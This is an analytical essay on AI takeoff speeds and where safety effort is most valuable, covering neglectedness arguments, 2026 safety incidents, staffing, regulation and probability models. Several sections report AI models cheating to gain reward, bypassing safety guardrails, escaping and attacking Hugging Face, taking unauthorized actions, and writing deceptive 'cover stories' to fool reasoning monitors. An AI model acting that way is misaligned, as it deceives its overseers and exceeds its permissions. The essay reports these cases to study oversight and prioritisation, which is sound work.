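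Developers learn from weaker systems, but so far they have learned more about security than about alignment. Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented many of the incidents, and OpenAI accepts that its controls were part of the problem. Better sandboxes and monitoring are worth having, but they don't explain why the models tried so hard to cheat. The incidents did provide evidence about that. Christiano had long considered it theoretically possible that training AI to seek reward would lead it to undermine human control, and he cited the recent incidents as a sign that the danger was real.

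The investigation also gave an early sign of how hard it will be to learn from more capable systems. OpenAI gave three outside researchers six days to examine well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million message-board entries, more than three people could read in that time. The researchers left much of the work to an OpenAI model that had taken part in the activity, and they had no access to the unreleased model behind 95% of the agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September the companies and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

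The timing of the incident is the detail most relevant to takeoff speed. About twelve weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the announcement of the training pause. If six years of progress happen in four, AI advances by the equivalent of about four months during a twelve-week delay. If they happen in one, AI advances by the equivalent of about seventeen months, and the lesson may no longer apply to the systems developers are then training. OpenAI's new procedures should shorten the delay, but incidents will probably also become harder to understand.

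This is good evidence that gradual takeoffs are easier to correct, but it is less useful for deciding how to divide today's effort. Developers will have all the knowledge they gained in 2026 however fast takeoff is, because they gained it before takeoff began.

### Playing to your outs

In card games, a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the hand. A player who can win only by drawing a queen should play as though the next card is a queen, because they will lose anyway if it isn't. In AI safety, people use "playing to your outs" to mean planning for the futures in which they can still succeed. Someone who thinks safety work can't succeed in a fast takeoff should therefore plan for a gradual one, even if it is unlikely.

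The logic is sound, and it follows from Cotton-Barratt's formula, which gives no weight to scenarios that extra work cannot change. The same reasoning excludes futures that will go well anyway, so it gives no reason to prioritize a gradual takeoff in which alignment turns out to be easy.

A card player knows what is in the deck and loses nothing by playing badly in hands that were already lost, but nobody knows which AI takeoffs are lost, and a plan made for one kind of takeoff can do harm in another. *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* gives the example of people who focus on the bleakest futures and conclude that a single safe, capable project has to win the race. According to the post, this thinking produced OpenAI. If takeoff turns out to be gradual, such a project adds another competitor to the race.

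The post also describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be solved by default. Colleagues told him to keep working because of the 1% chance that it wouldn't be. According to the post, 1% of something enormous is still enormous, but people should notice when their top priority has arguably become a hundred times less important. It recommends spreading bets across different possible futures.

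In 2022, Yudkowsky warned against planning on convenient assumptions. Someone who finds the real situation hopeless assumes something that would make it manageable, then makes another assumption to get past the next obstacle. Each assumption feels reasonable, but after a few of them the person is planning carefully for a world that almost certainly does not exist.

A plan becomes much less likely to work as it depends on more assumptions. To use invented numbers, suppose a plan works only if takeoff is not fast (60% likely), today's alignment methods continue to work on superhuman AI (40%), governments act competently (40%) and the leading companies cooperate (50%). If these are independent, the chance that all four hold is about 5%. If each estimate is also one and a half times too high, an easy mistake when one hopes something is true, the chance is about 1%. A plan that needed only the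 first assumption would have a 60% chance of being relevant. By the original estimates, the plan with four assumptions would therefore have to do more than twelve times as much good, if its assumptions held, to be worth choosing.

Multiplying like this can also be too pessimistic. Governments are more likely to act competently if they have years to do it, and companies are more likely to cooperate if governments are competent. If the last three chances rise to 50%, 60% and 70% given a slower takeoff, the combined chance is 13%. The plan might also partly succeed if one assumption failed, but it would still be irrelevant in most futures.

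Planning for a gradual takeoff already relies on one assumption, though a fairly likely one, so the projects most likely to help are those that need no others. Tests that expose bad alignment methods, and ways of investigating incidents faster, would be useful even if governments were slow to act, companies kept racing and today's favorite methods failed.

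## Will companies and governments solve slow-takeoff problems anyway?

Safety work that would help in a gradual takeoff may be wasted if a company would have done it anyway. OpenAI, for example, has plenty of its own reasons to investigate incidents faster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scarcity argument, written for the Global Priorities Project, assumes that a slow takeoff will bring in many more people. But those people make a problem less neglected only if they work on it.

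### Shlegeris's argument and Wentworth's reply

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the kind of work safety researchers do depends on takeoff speed. In a fast takeoff, the danger of an AI takeover never becomes much more obvious than it was in 2022. Few outsiders have a reason to work on it, so people who worry about catastrophe do most of the research. They can work like scientists in any other field, picking a technical problem and trying to solve it.

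In a slow takeoff, AI is already very important before it reaches human level, and many alignment failures appear first in products too weak to threaten anyone's survival. Companies assign large numbers of people to work on these failures, so today's safety researchers are the early members of a much larger team. The later members will be in charge of the powerful systems, but they may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Today's researchers can help most by working out what the later members will leave undone. This requires predicting what people will notice as well as technical judgment, because it depends on which problems will be obvious, to whom, and when.

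For this reason, Shlegeris had changed his mind about Christiano and Irving's well-known early research on scalable oversight, which proposed methods such as debate between AI systems. He came to think that developers would obviously use simple versions of these methods. On this view, the research was valuable because it explored how far the methods could go, which developers in a hurry might not do.

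John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, agreed that the two kinds of world differ but denied that a slow takeoff would make the danger more obvious. He argued that companies have a financial reason to remove faults that customers can see, so they train their systems until the faults stop showing. Training on human ratings, which several major developers had recently adopted, rewards whatever the raters approve of, including behavior with faults they can't see. The systems that look most successful at any time will therefore be those whose training favored hidden problems over visible ones.

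Shlegeris replied that people notice even slight misalignment in products they use. He thought most machine-learning researchers already agreed that Facebook's news feed optimized for clicks in a way people disliked, and that they knew this largely from using it. He added that small AI catastrophes would make the danger even more obvious.

Wentworth thought this account ended too early. If users dislike a feed optimized for clicks, Facebook switches to another measure. An echo chamber lasts longer because each user likes what they see, but people still notice it in other people's feeds and complain. The faults that last are the ones nobody notices or traces back to the feed, and fixing visible faults can create more hidden ones.

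Two other participants raised problems with relying on industry. One imagined engineers who fix a self-driving car with 1,001 separate patches, such as a slight preference for looking at street signs. The car drives well most of the time, but the patches are useless for aligning anything else. The other pointed out that, by most reasonable definitions of alignment, people with no special concern about catastrophe were already doing most of the research in 2022. Like every count of safety work, this one depends on the definition used. It is true if "alignment" includes making a chatbot polite, but much less clear if it includes only methods meant to work on superintelligence.

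### What had happened by December 2026

The events of 2026 support Shlegeris's claim that people learn from small disasters. After its models attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training and began monitoring its riskiest work more closely. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for it, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). In a 2021 forum discussion, one writer expected that a trillion-dollar company would give up 10% of its budget for safety only under a great deal of public pressure. OpenAI's 20% applies only to some of its work, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the company accepted a substantial cost within weeks.

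The attack was only one cause of the change; a test result also prompted it. On August 7, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk, a threshold the company had defined in advance in its safety framework. Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, and paused some of its training only after its own agents had taken unauthorized actions. One case proves little, but companies seem to learn more from their own disasters than from other companies' disasters.

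There is also evidence for Wentworth's mechanism. Developers have long monitored models by having them write out their reasoning before they act. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources, some of whom described internal models that hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive "cover story" for the monitors. Models have also become better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. This is close to what Wentworth predicted, but the sources are anonymous, and training against visible faults may not be the only cause. More capable models might also write down less of their reasoning because they need fewer written steps.

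Wentworth's forecast has held up less well than the mechanism he described. He expected that the danger would never look much more obvious than it did in 2022. By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones. Anthropic's alignment lead had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Researchers with access to the models found the concealment because they were looking for it. Nobody can count the faults that are still hidden, so any record of this kind will make Shlegeris look more right than he is.

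### How much work the alarm has produced

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI have about 373 full-time safety staff out of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026). OpenAI has about 200 of them, xAI has two or three, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic together have around 170. The count does not define a safety job, and may include content moderators or policy writers as well as alignment researchers.

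Safety's share is slightly higher when measured by computing power. Anthropic estimates that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research and development done by AI used about 12%. Anthropic published these figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where it said it would expect them to shift if companies coordinated on a slower pace.

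The money figures are rougher. EA Crux Project's *Safety Spending at Scale* estimates that the world spent $700 million to $1.25 billion on AI safety in 2025, more than half of it inside the leading AI companies. US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion that year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Safety spending was about 0.2 to 0.4% of that investment, but this ratio compares worldwide spending with American investment, so only its order of magnitude is informative.

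Academic research has shifted the most. Safety's share of papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, according to a count in which a language model read every title and abstract.

| Measure | Safety | Total | Safety relative to total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff at four companies, March 2026 | About 373 | Over 11,000 | 3.4% |
| Anthropic's AI R&D compute, one week in July 2026 | – | – | About 6% |
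| Papers at three main conferences, 2026 | – | – | 8.3% |
| Money, 2025 | $0.7–1.25 billion worldwide | $285.9 billion in US private investment | 0.2–0.4% |

Shares like these show whether safety is keeping up with the rest of AI, but Cotton-Barratt's formula depends on the total amount of safety work. EA Crux Project estimates that safety spending is growing by 35 to 50% a year. At that rate, spending would take 11 to 15 years to reach a hundred times its present level. In a three-year takeoff, it would reach only about 2.5 to 3.4 times its present level. The large increase that Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected would therefore require a much longer takeoff, a shock that abruptly raised budgets, or AI systems doing the work.

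AI systems could quickly increase the total amount of labor on safety. If safety kept a 6% share of Anthropic's research compute while automation multiplied research labor by several hundred, safety labor would also grow several hundredfold. The share of compute that safety gets today might then matter more than the number of people working on it today, provided that people could check the results.

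Companies can also lose the safety researchers they have. A former OpenAI researcher said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that more safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. Some who leave continue the work elsewhere, though usually without access to the strongest models. Epoch AI found that growth in the companies' job openings was particularly concentrated in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Customers pay most directly for these roles, although job postings show only whom a company wants to hire, not whom it employs.

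### Problems that customers notice

Companies will probably do most of the work on faults that annoy or endanger customers, such as wrong answers and agents that delete files. A safety researcher who spends a year making a chatbot slightly more reliable is competing with thousands of engineers who have the same goal, better equipment and a product to sell. But customers are imperfect judges. Some users want the flattering GPT-4o back, for example, and companies may leave faults in place if customers don't object to them.

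Security is partly in this group. A customer who gives an AI agent access to company files cares whether it will break into another company's servers, and the attacked company would care even more. That helps explain why the July attack brought a faster response than earlier escapes, which had stayed inside OpenAI.

This source of pressure weakens just as takeoff begins if companies keep their strongest models to themselves. Mills reports that Anthropic and OpenAI staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use and give customers narrower products. Users noticed what was wrong with Facebook's news feed, but they were using it every day, whereas these customers would have no direct experience of the systems most likely to cause a takeover.

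### Problems that regulators can measure

Regulators work best with things they can count or check, such as whether a company reported an incident on time. Three US state laws set requirements of this kind for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report incidents, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster,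 2026).

These laws create permanent jobs for people who read frameworks and follow up on incidents, so they make that work less neglected. They do less to pressure companies directly. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), so a $1 million fine would cost it less than ten minutes of revenue. The reporting rules in California and New York would not have covered even the July attack.

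Other parts of government are also paying attention. In October, a new federal body called the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and assigned a member to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT harms minors and using a legal template from an earlier case against Meta. The risk that an AI might deceive its developers in 2028 lacks the victims, witnesses and established law that exist for harm to children.

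Political money has moved in the same direction. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that began with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the quarter before the 2026 midterm elections, while pro-safety funds had become a major source of money. That should produce more laws, but not necessarily the ones that matter most in a takeoff. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, raises the possibility that safety rules are a convenient way for big US developers to control the market as cheaper Chinese models erode their lead. A company with that motive would push for rules its rivals find expensive, whether or not those rules make its own models safer.

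Regulators could measure more than they do now. For example, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that independent auditors verify how each company divides its computing power. Outsiders could then compare Anthropic's voluntary 6% with other companies' figures.

### Problems that nobody is paid to solve

**Deceptive behavior under testing.** A company gains somewhat less from knowing whether a model behaves the same way outside testing than it does from the model passing its safety tests, but it still has reasons to find out. Anthropic and OpenAI hold powerful models they don't feel able to release, so better control would be worth a lot of money. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, and a company that relies on automated researchers has good reason to care whether they sabotage its experiments. But a model that has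 stopped deceiving its testers and a model that deceives them more skillfully produce the same test results, and either would let the company go ahead.

Outside evaluators are the main response so far. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are far better than giving three researchers six days, as OpenAI did after the July attack. But they involve perhaps a few dozen people, who depend on continued access from the companies they assess.

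**Concentration of power.** The people best placed to prevent a company or government from gaining overwhelming power are often the ones who would hold it. Anthropic has done more than most companies to limit itself. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a duty to balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity, and a trust of outsiders with no financial interest in the company that generally elects most of the board. It also reports that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Voting rights also do not determine who may give orders to a superintelligent model that the company uses internally.

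Solving one slow-takeoff problem could make another worse. Keeping the strongest models inside a few companies would protect the public from a dangerous release, but it would also give those companies abilities nobody else had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

**Coordination between rivals.** Every company might prefer that all of them be more careful, but a company that is careful alone loses customers. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will host outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't use AI to improve AI. Both positions make sense for a single company, but no company will slow down if they all hold them.

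This problem has received more attention than concentration of power. OpenAI's policy chief said in September that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies hope to launch a joint standards body by early 2027, without government oversight (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Shared standards would let each company spend more on safety without falling behind the other two. The standards would do little about a competitor that had not joined, and a body run by the companies may find it hard to punish its own members.

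Employees see problems before customers and regulators do, and AI companies can't easily replace the best of them. In October, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) described elite researchers leading a rebellion that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees may be the strongest force working on problems that aren't profitable to solve. But they told Mills that they feared executives would choose profits over safety, so their influence evidently has limits.

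### How much neglect remains

The earlier worked example counted all safety work together, with 25,000 useful researcher-years in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slower one. The result changes if we split the work between visible and hidden problems. Suppose each kind gets half of the 20,000 researcher-years done before takeoff, but visible problems get 95% of the work done during takeoff. The chance of a fast takeoff is still 40%.

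| Type of problem | Total work in a fast takeoff | Total work in a slower takeoff | Value of extra fast-takeoff work relative to slower-takeoff work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 14,750 | 86,000 | 3.9 |
| Hidden | 10,250 | 14,000 | 0.9 |
| All together | 25,000 | 100,000 | 2.7 |

Fast-takeoff work loses its advantage on hidden problems, because hardly anyone else would start working on them even in a slower takeoff. If 20% of the new work went to hidden problems instead of 5%, the figure would be 1.6. The split is invented, but it shows that the scarcity argument applies mainly to problems that other people will notice.

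It also supports Shlegeris's advice. In the slower takeoff, an extra researcher-year on a hidden problem is worth about six times as much as one on a visible problem, compared with only 1.4 times in the fast takeoff. Choosing the right problem therefore matters much more when takeoff is slower.

The next table gives a judgment for each kind of problem. The last column is a guess at how long takeoff would have to last for attention that began only during takeoff to help much.

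| Problem | Who gains from solving it | How far attention lowers neglectedness | Takeoff length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in everyday products | Companies and their customers | Almost completely | A few months |
| Escapes and break-ins | Companies, customers and their targets | A great deal since July 2026 | Six months to a year |
| Incident reporting and audits | Regulators and the public | Moderately, and more each year | Two years or more |
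| Deceptive behavior under testing | Everyone, but a company can profit from a model that only looks honest | Somewhat | Unknown, probably several years |
| Coordination between rivals | All of them, if all take part | Somewhat | A year or two, if no company is far ahead |
| Concentration of power | Almost everyone except those who would hold it | Very little | Mostly too late once one actor has a clear lead |

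### Does attention arrive in time?

In a slower takeoff, problems get more attention after takeoff has begun, but some of it will come too late. Illinois signed its law in July 2026, and the first audits come in 2028, about a year and a half later at the earliest. If legislators passed a similar law on the first day of a one-year takeoff, audits would begin about six months after the takeoff ended. They would begin halfway through a three-year takeoff and cover most of a ten-year one. Companies can act faster, as OpenAI did in August, but mainly on problems they already want to solve.

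The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, modeled why early work is worth more. In his model, a company divides its computing power during takeoff among improving AI, safety research and serving customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk from then on. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early in takeoff, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Committing to a fixed share for safety before anyone knows which methods will work has little downside in the model, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable.

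The percentages depend on Gan's assumptions, above all that computing power reliably produces useful safety knowledge. This assumption is doubtful for deceptive behavior, where nobody can be sure that a result is real. The model is more informative about incentives. Under the plan, a company would give its customers less at the start of takeoff, when competition for them may be fiercest, to reduce risk for everyone, including its rivals. A company left to itself will probably do less of this, and do it later, than the plan specifies.

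## Is effort worth most at intermediate takeoff speeds?

A takeoff lasting a few weeks may leave too little time for any realistic amount of safety work to succeed. One lasting thirty years may give companies and governments so many chances to correct their mistakes that another research team changes nothing. If both are true, extra effort is most likely to decide the outcome in takeoffs that last a few years.

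An early comment under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post suggested concentrating on intermediate takeoffs. The commenter was apparently Brian Tomasik, since the comment links to his essay defending a gradual takeoff, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*. He favored intermediate takeoffs because takeoffs of months or less seemed improbable, and because people who got involved early might shape how society approached a slower one. He did not argue that fast takeoffs were hopeless. The evidence as of late 2026 makes a fast takeoff about as likely as an intermediate one, so the case for focusing on intermediate takeoffs now has to rest on how much difference extra work makes in them.

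### An S-shaped model

A simple model shows when that case works. It is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data:

chance of success = R^k / (R^k + D^k)

R is the total useful work done before the deadline, and D is the amount that would give an even chance of success. A higher exponent k means that people know more precisely how much work is needed. At k = 1, they are 80% sure that it is between a ninth of D and nine times D. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the work needed for the steam engine and for the Apollo program. At k = 3, they are 80% sure that it is between about half of D and twice D.

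The table gives the value of extra work in units of 1/D. A value of 0.25 means that extra work equal to 1% of D raises the chance of success by 0.25 percentage points.

| Total work | Chance of success, k = 1 | Value of extra work, k = 1 | Chance of success, k = 3 | Value of extra work, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of D | 9% | 0.83 | 0.1% | 0.03 |
| Equal to D | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
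| Ten times D | 91% | 0.008 | 99.9% | 0.0003 |

The argument for the middle says that extra work is worth little both when the world is nearly safe and when it is nearly lost. The first claim holds however well people know the difficulty of the problem, but the second holds only if they know it well. At k = 1, extra work is worth over three times as much with a 9% chance of success as with a 50% chance, because so little other work is being done in the 9% case.

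Even with good knowledge, extra work is worth most where success is less likely than failure. For k above 1, the value of extra work peaks where the chance of success is (k − 1) / 2k, which is a quarter at k = 2 and a third at k = 3. This chance approaches a half only as k grows and the uncertainty disappears. At k = 1 or below there is no peak, and extra work is always worth more when less total work is done.

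Much of the disagreement comes from how people draw the curve. The reader who asked about difficulty under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post pictured an S-shaped curve. The person who replied accepted that shape if the horizontal axis was logarithmic, with each step multiplying the total work by the same amount. But an hour of work doesn't do the most good where the curve is steepest on such an axis. At k = 1, going from a hundredth of D to a tenth adds 8 percentage points, and going from a tenth of D to D adds 41. The second step looks better on the graph, but it takes ten times as much work, so it adds only half as much per researcher-year.

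An S-shape on an ordinary axis is a much stronger claim. According to the reply, it requires a "very good understanding of what the problem actually is" and good reason to trust that understanding.

In MIRI's 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional security expert has that kind of understanding. An investor asks the expert to help a startup that builds trading drones and whose boss dismisses security concerns. The expert puts the odds against a secure product at a million to one and thinks good advice might improve them to 200,000 to one. That would multiply the chance of success by five but leave it at about 0.0005%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, the same fivefold improvement in the odds would have raised it to 47%.

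The expert can dismiss the startup because people have built secure systems before and know what it takes, whereas nobody has aligned a superintelligence. Still, someone can call a fast takeoff hopeless without knowing the difficulty precisely, as long as they are sure that it far exceeds the work available. The model leaves out this case because it assumes people are equally uncertain in both directions.

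### The model applied to takeoff speeds

The earlier worked example assumed 25,000 useful researcher-years of safety work in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slower one. Suppose we split the slower case into an intermediate takeoff with 60,000 and a slow one with 180,000, which average 100,000 when weighted by probability. We use the central guesses of 40% for fast, 40% for intermediate and 20% for slow, and set D to 60,000 for both intermediate and slow takeoffs. The table shows the probability-weighted value of an extra researcher-year aimed at each speed, relative to one aimed at an intermediate takeoff.

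| How well people know the difficulty (80% sure) | Fast, equally hard | Fast, four times as hard | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a factor of 23 (k = 0.7) | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| Within a factor of 9 (k = 1) | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.13 |
| Within a factor of 2 (k = 3) | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Effort is worth more in an intermediate takeoff than in a fast one in half the cases. If speed does not make the problem harder, this is true only when we know the problem's difficulty well. If speed makes the problem four times as hard, it is true even with the vague knowledge represented by k = 1. A fast takeoff is probably harder to survive, but nobody knows whether it is 1.5 times as hard or 50 times.

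The low figures for slow takeoff depend on people spending those 180,000 researcher-years on the right problems. In the previous section's breakdown by type of work, hidden problems got only 14,000 researcher-years even in a slower takeoff. Deceptive AI or a gradual loss of human influence could therefore leave a slow takeoff far from safe.

The best takeoff speed to aim at also depends on how hard the problem is overall. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* argues the same about timelines. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect most of the danger to lie in unusually short timelines, perhaps around the shortest fifth, and concentrate on those. If they think catastrophe is very likely, they should concentrate on long timelines, where there is still a chance of avoiding it.

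The same thing happens with takeoff speed in the model. At k = 3, an intermediate takeoff is the best target when D is 60,000. If D is 20,000 at every speed, work aimed at a fast takeoff is worth about 16 times as much as work aimed at an intermediate one. If D is 600,000, a slow takeoff is the best target, by a factor of about four. So even when the difficulty is well known, an intermediate takeoff is the best target only if the difficulty falls in the right range. If people knew the difficulty only to within a factor of ten, they could not tell which of these cases they were in.

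### The most dangerous stage of takeoff

The middle may also matter most in another sense. Cotton-Barratt has argued that the greatest danger comes partway through takeoff, when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. The argument concerns the "safety tax", Cotton-Barratt's term for how much people have to invest in safety to stay safe.

On this view, the tax starts low because AI about as smart as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build an independent power base or to run a leading AI laboratory in secret. It might hide inside an existing laboratory and steer its work, but the staff could look for signs of this. The tax is also fairly low by the time AI is strongly superintelligent, because somebody will have worked out much of the theory of supervising and aligning such systems. The tax is higher in between, when AI is dangerous and the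 theory is still incomplete.

Automation could make this stage worse. AI systems may learn to do capabilities research before safety research, because gains in capability are easier to measure than gains in safety. Cotton-Barratt expects capabilities research to lose this advantage as AI gets better at judging research without simple scores. One reader doubted that this would happen by default, since philosophy has few clear right answers to train on. The reader gave superintelligence only a 30 or 40% chance of being competent enough at philosophy to avoid a catastrophe, even if it was trying to do what people wanted.

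Every takeoff that goes far enough passes through this stage, so the argument does not directly favor intermediate speeds. But speed may matter because it changes how long the stage lasts. If the dangerous stage covers two years' worth of progress at the old pace, it lasts four months at six times that pace and a year at twice that pace. A year might be long enough for companies to agree to spend more on safety, especially if somebody has prepared the agreement in advance. Cotton-Barratt recommends political work of this kind, along with speeding up uses of AI that help people do safety research or coordinate. Work on the earliest human-level systems should continue too, because the danger from them comes first and nobody can address it later.

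Fast takeoff also looks less neglected if we measure safety work as a share of all AI work. Tomasik points out that a sudden rush of interest in AI would bring in more people to think about safety as well as to build AI. The ratio between the two groups might be no worse than in a slower takeoff, though everything would happen in less time. New researchers also need time to become useful, and Tomasik thought this would take years in AI development.

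### What Forethought's estimates show

The January 2026 Forethought note also finds that leverage peaks in the middle, but it compares dates instead of takeoff speeds. In it, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, whose estimates appeared earlier, consider full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of the current leading US companies very likely achieves this first, and governments have barely begun to use AI. In the 2035 scenario, society has had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. In the 2045 scenario, China is about as likely as the US to be in the lead.

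MacAskill and Taylor use "takeover impact" to mean the benefit of making an AI takeover less likely, and "trajectory impact" to mean the benefit of improving futures in which AI doesn't take over, for example by preventing coups.

The table breaks down their estimates of the value of a future without a takeover. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best achievable, and that any one of four failures would prevent such a future. They considered simplifications like these too strong but useful for a rough calculation. Each cell gives Taylor's estimate followed by MacAskill's, and each chance is conditional on avoiding the failures above it.

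| Estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80% | 80%, 87% | 75%, 80% |
| Chance of avoiding other catastrophes | 97%, 99% | 96%, 97% | 95%, 96% |
| Chance that enough people with good enough values have power | 57%, 16% | 65%, 20% | 55%, 14% |
| Chance of avoiding later failures of reflection or bargaining | 50%, 35% | 55%, 42% | 40%, 40% |
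| Value of the future | 0.21, 0.044 | 0.27, 0.068 | 0.14, 0.043 |

Taylor's four chances for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but does not change the order.

In both Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates, more than four-fifths of the improvement between 2027 and 2035 comes from the chances of good enough values and of avoiding later failures. These are also the least certain inputs. Taylor called the numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill felt particularly unsure about the chance of avoiding later failures.

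If the two scenarios are equally likely, then on Taylor's totals, someone should work on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce takeover risk by at least 29% more there than in the 2035 scenario. On MacAskill's totals, the minimum is 54%. Someone who could lower the risk by 1 percentage point in 2035 would therefore have to lower it by about 1.3 points in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. If 2027 were half as likely as 2035, they would have to lower it by about 2.6 or 3.1 points.

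MacAskill and Taylor thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately plausibly meet the threshold and should focus on the short timeline, which leaves little time to train anyone else. They thought funders probably should not focus on it, because few projects could make good use of tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. They advised funders to aim at dates closer to 2035 instead. A later date gives new organizations time to grow, and funders may eventually be able to buy the labor of safe human-level AI, which they could scale up much faster than a human workforce.

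Waiting also lets resources grow. According to the note, the effective altruism community, which has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, has in the past grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, resources would be two to six times as large after eight years, though a movement can lose its money or drift from its goals.

For trajectory impact, MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommended planning for dates around 2045. They expected takeover to be less likely by then, so the futures this work improves would be more likely to happen. They could not tell whether later work would improve those futures more. People will understand the problems better in twenty years, but safety researchers will probably have less influence over AI projects than now, especially if governments or Chinese companies run them.

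The note links the arrival date of human-level AI to takeoff speed in two ways. First, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, human-level AI arrives later and takeoff is slower. Second, several feedback loops could drive takeoff, and AI will probably automate the fast software loop before the slower ones that involve designing and manufacturing chips. An early takeoff is therefore more likely to be driven by software improvements alone.

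But the peak at 2035 has little to do with an ideal takeoff speed, because most of the later decline comes from the growing influence of China and other authoritarian governments, which depends on the date. A five-year takeoff that began in 2028 would give China some time to catch up, but far less than a wait until 2045. Without this effect, most of the note's arguments favor a slower takeoff. A longer takeoff would still mean more years in which people could use AI to make biological weapons or rival powers could go to war, but both authors thought this made only a small difference.

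MacAskill and Taylor also doubted their own result. They had started out thinking that the future would probably be more valuable on longer timelines, because short ones seemed so chaotic, and had not fully appreciated how much China's growing influence mattered. They thought including the value of the future was more important than any of the numbers. Only about a year now remains before the end of 2027, so even an experienced researcher can do less for that scenario than when the note came out.

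Trevor Levin reached a different conclusion later in 2026, in Multiplier, the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Compared with a world where the important decisions come between 2029 and 2036, Levin gave work three times as much leverage if they come earlier and a third as much if they come later. These weights fall with time and have no peak in the middle. They come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and Levin warned that they might be totally wrong.

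Levin combined them with Greenblatt's estimates of when the important decisions will happen:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Share after weighting by leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% |

The weights can change a career decision. Levin imagined someone who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. With the unweighted shares, taking the degree scores 63 and starting work immediately scores 60. With the weighted shares, the degree scores 60 and starting immediately scores 87.

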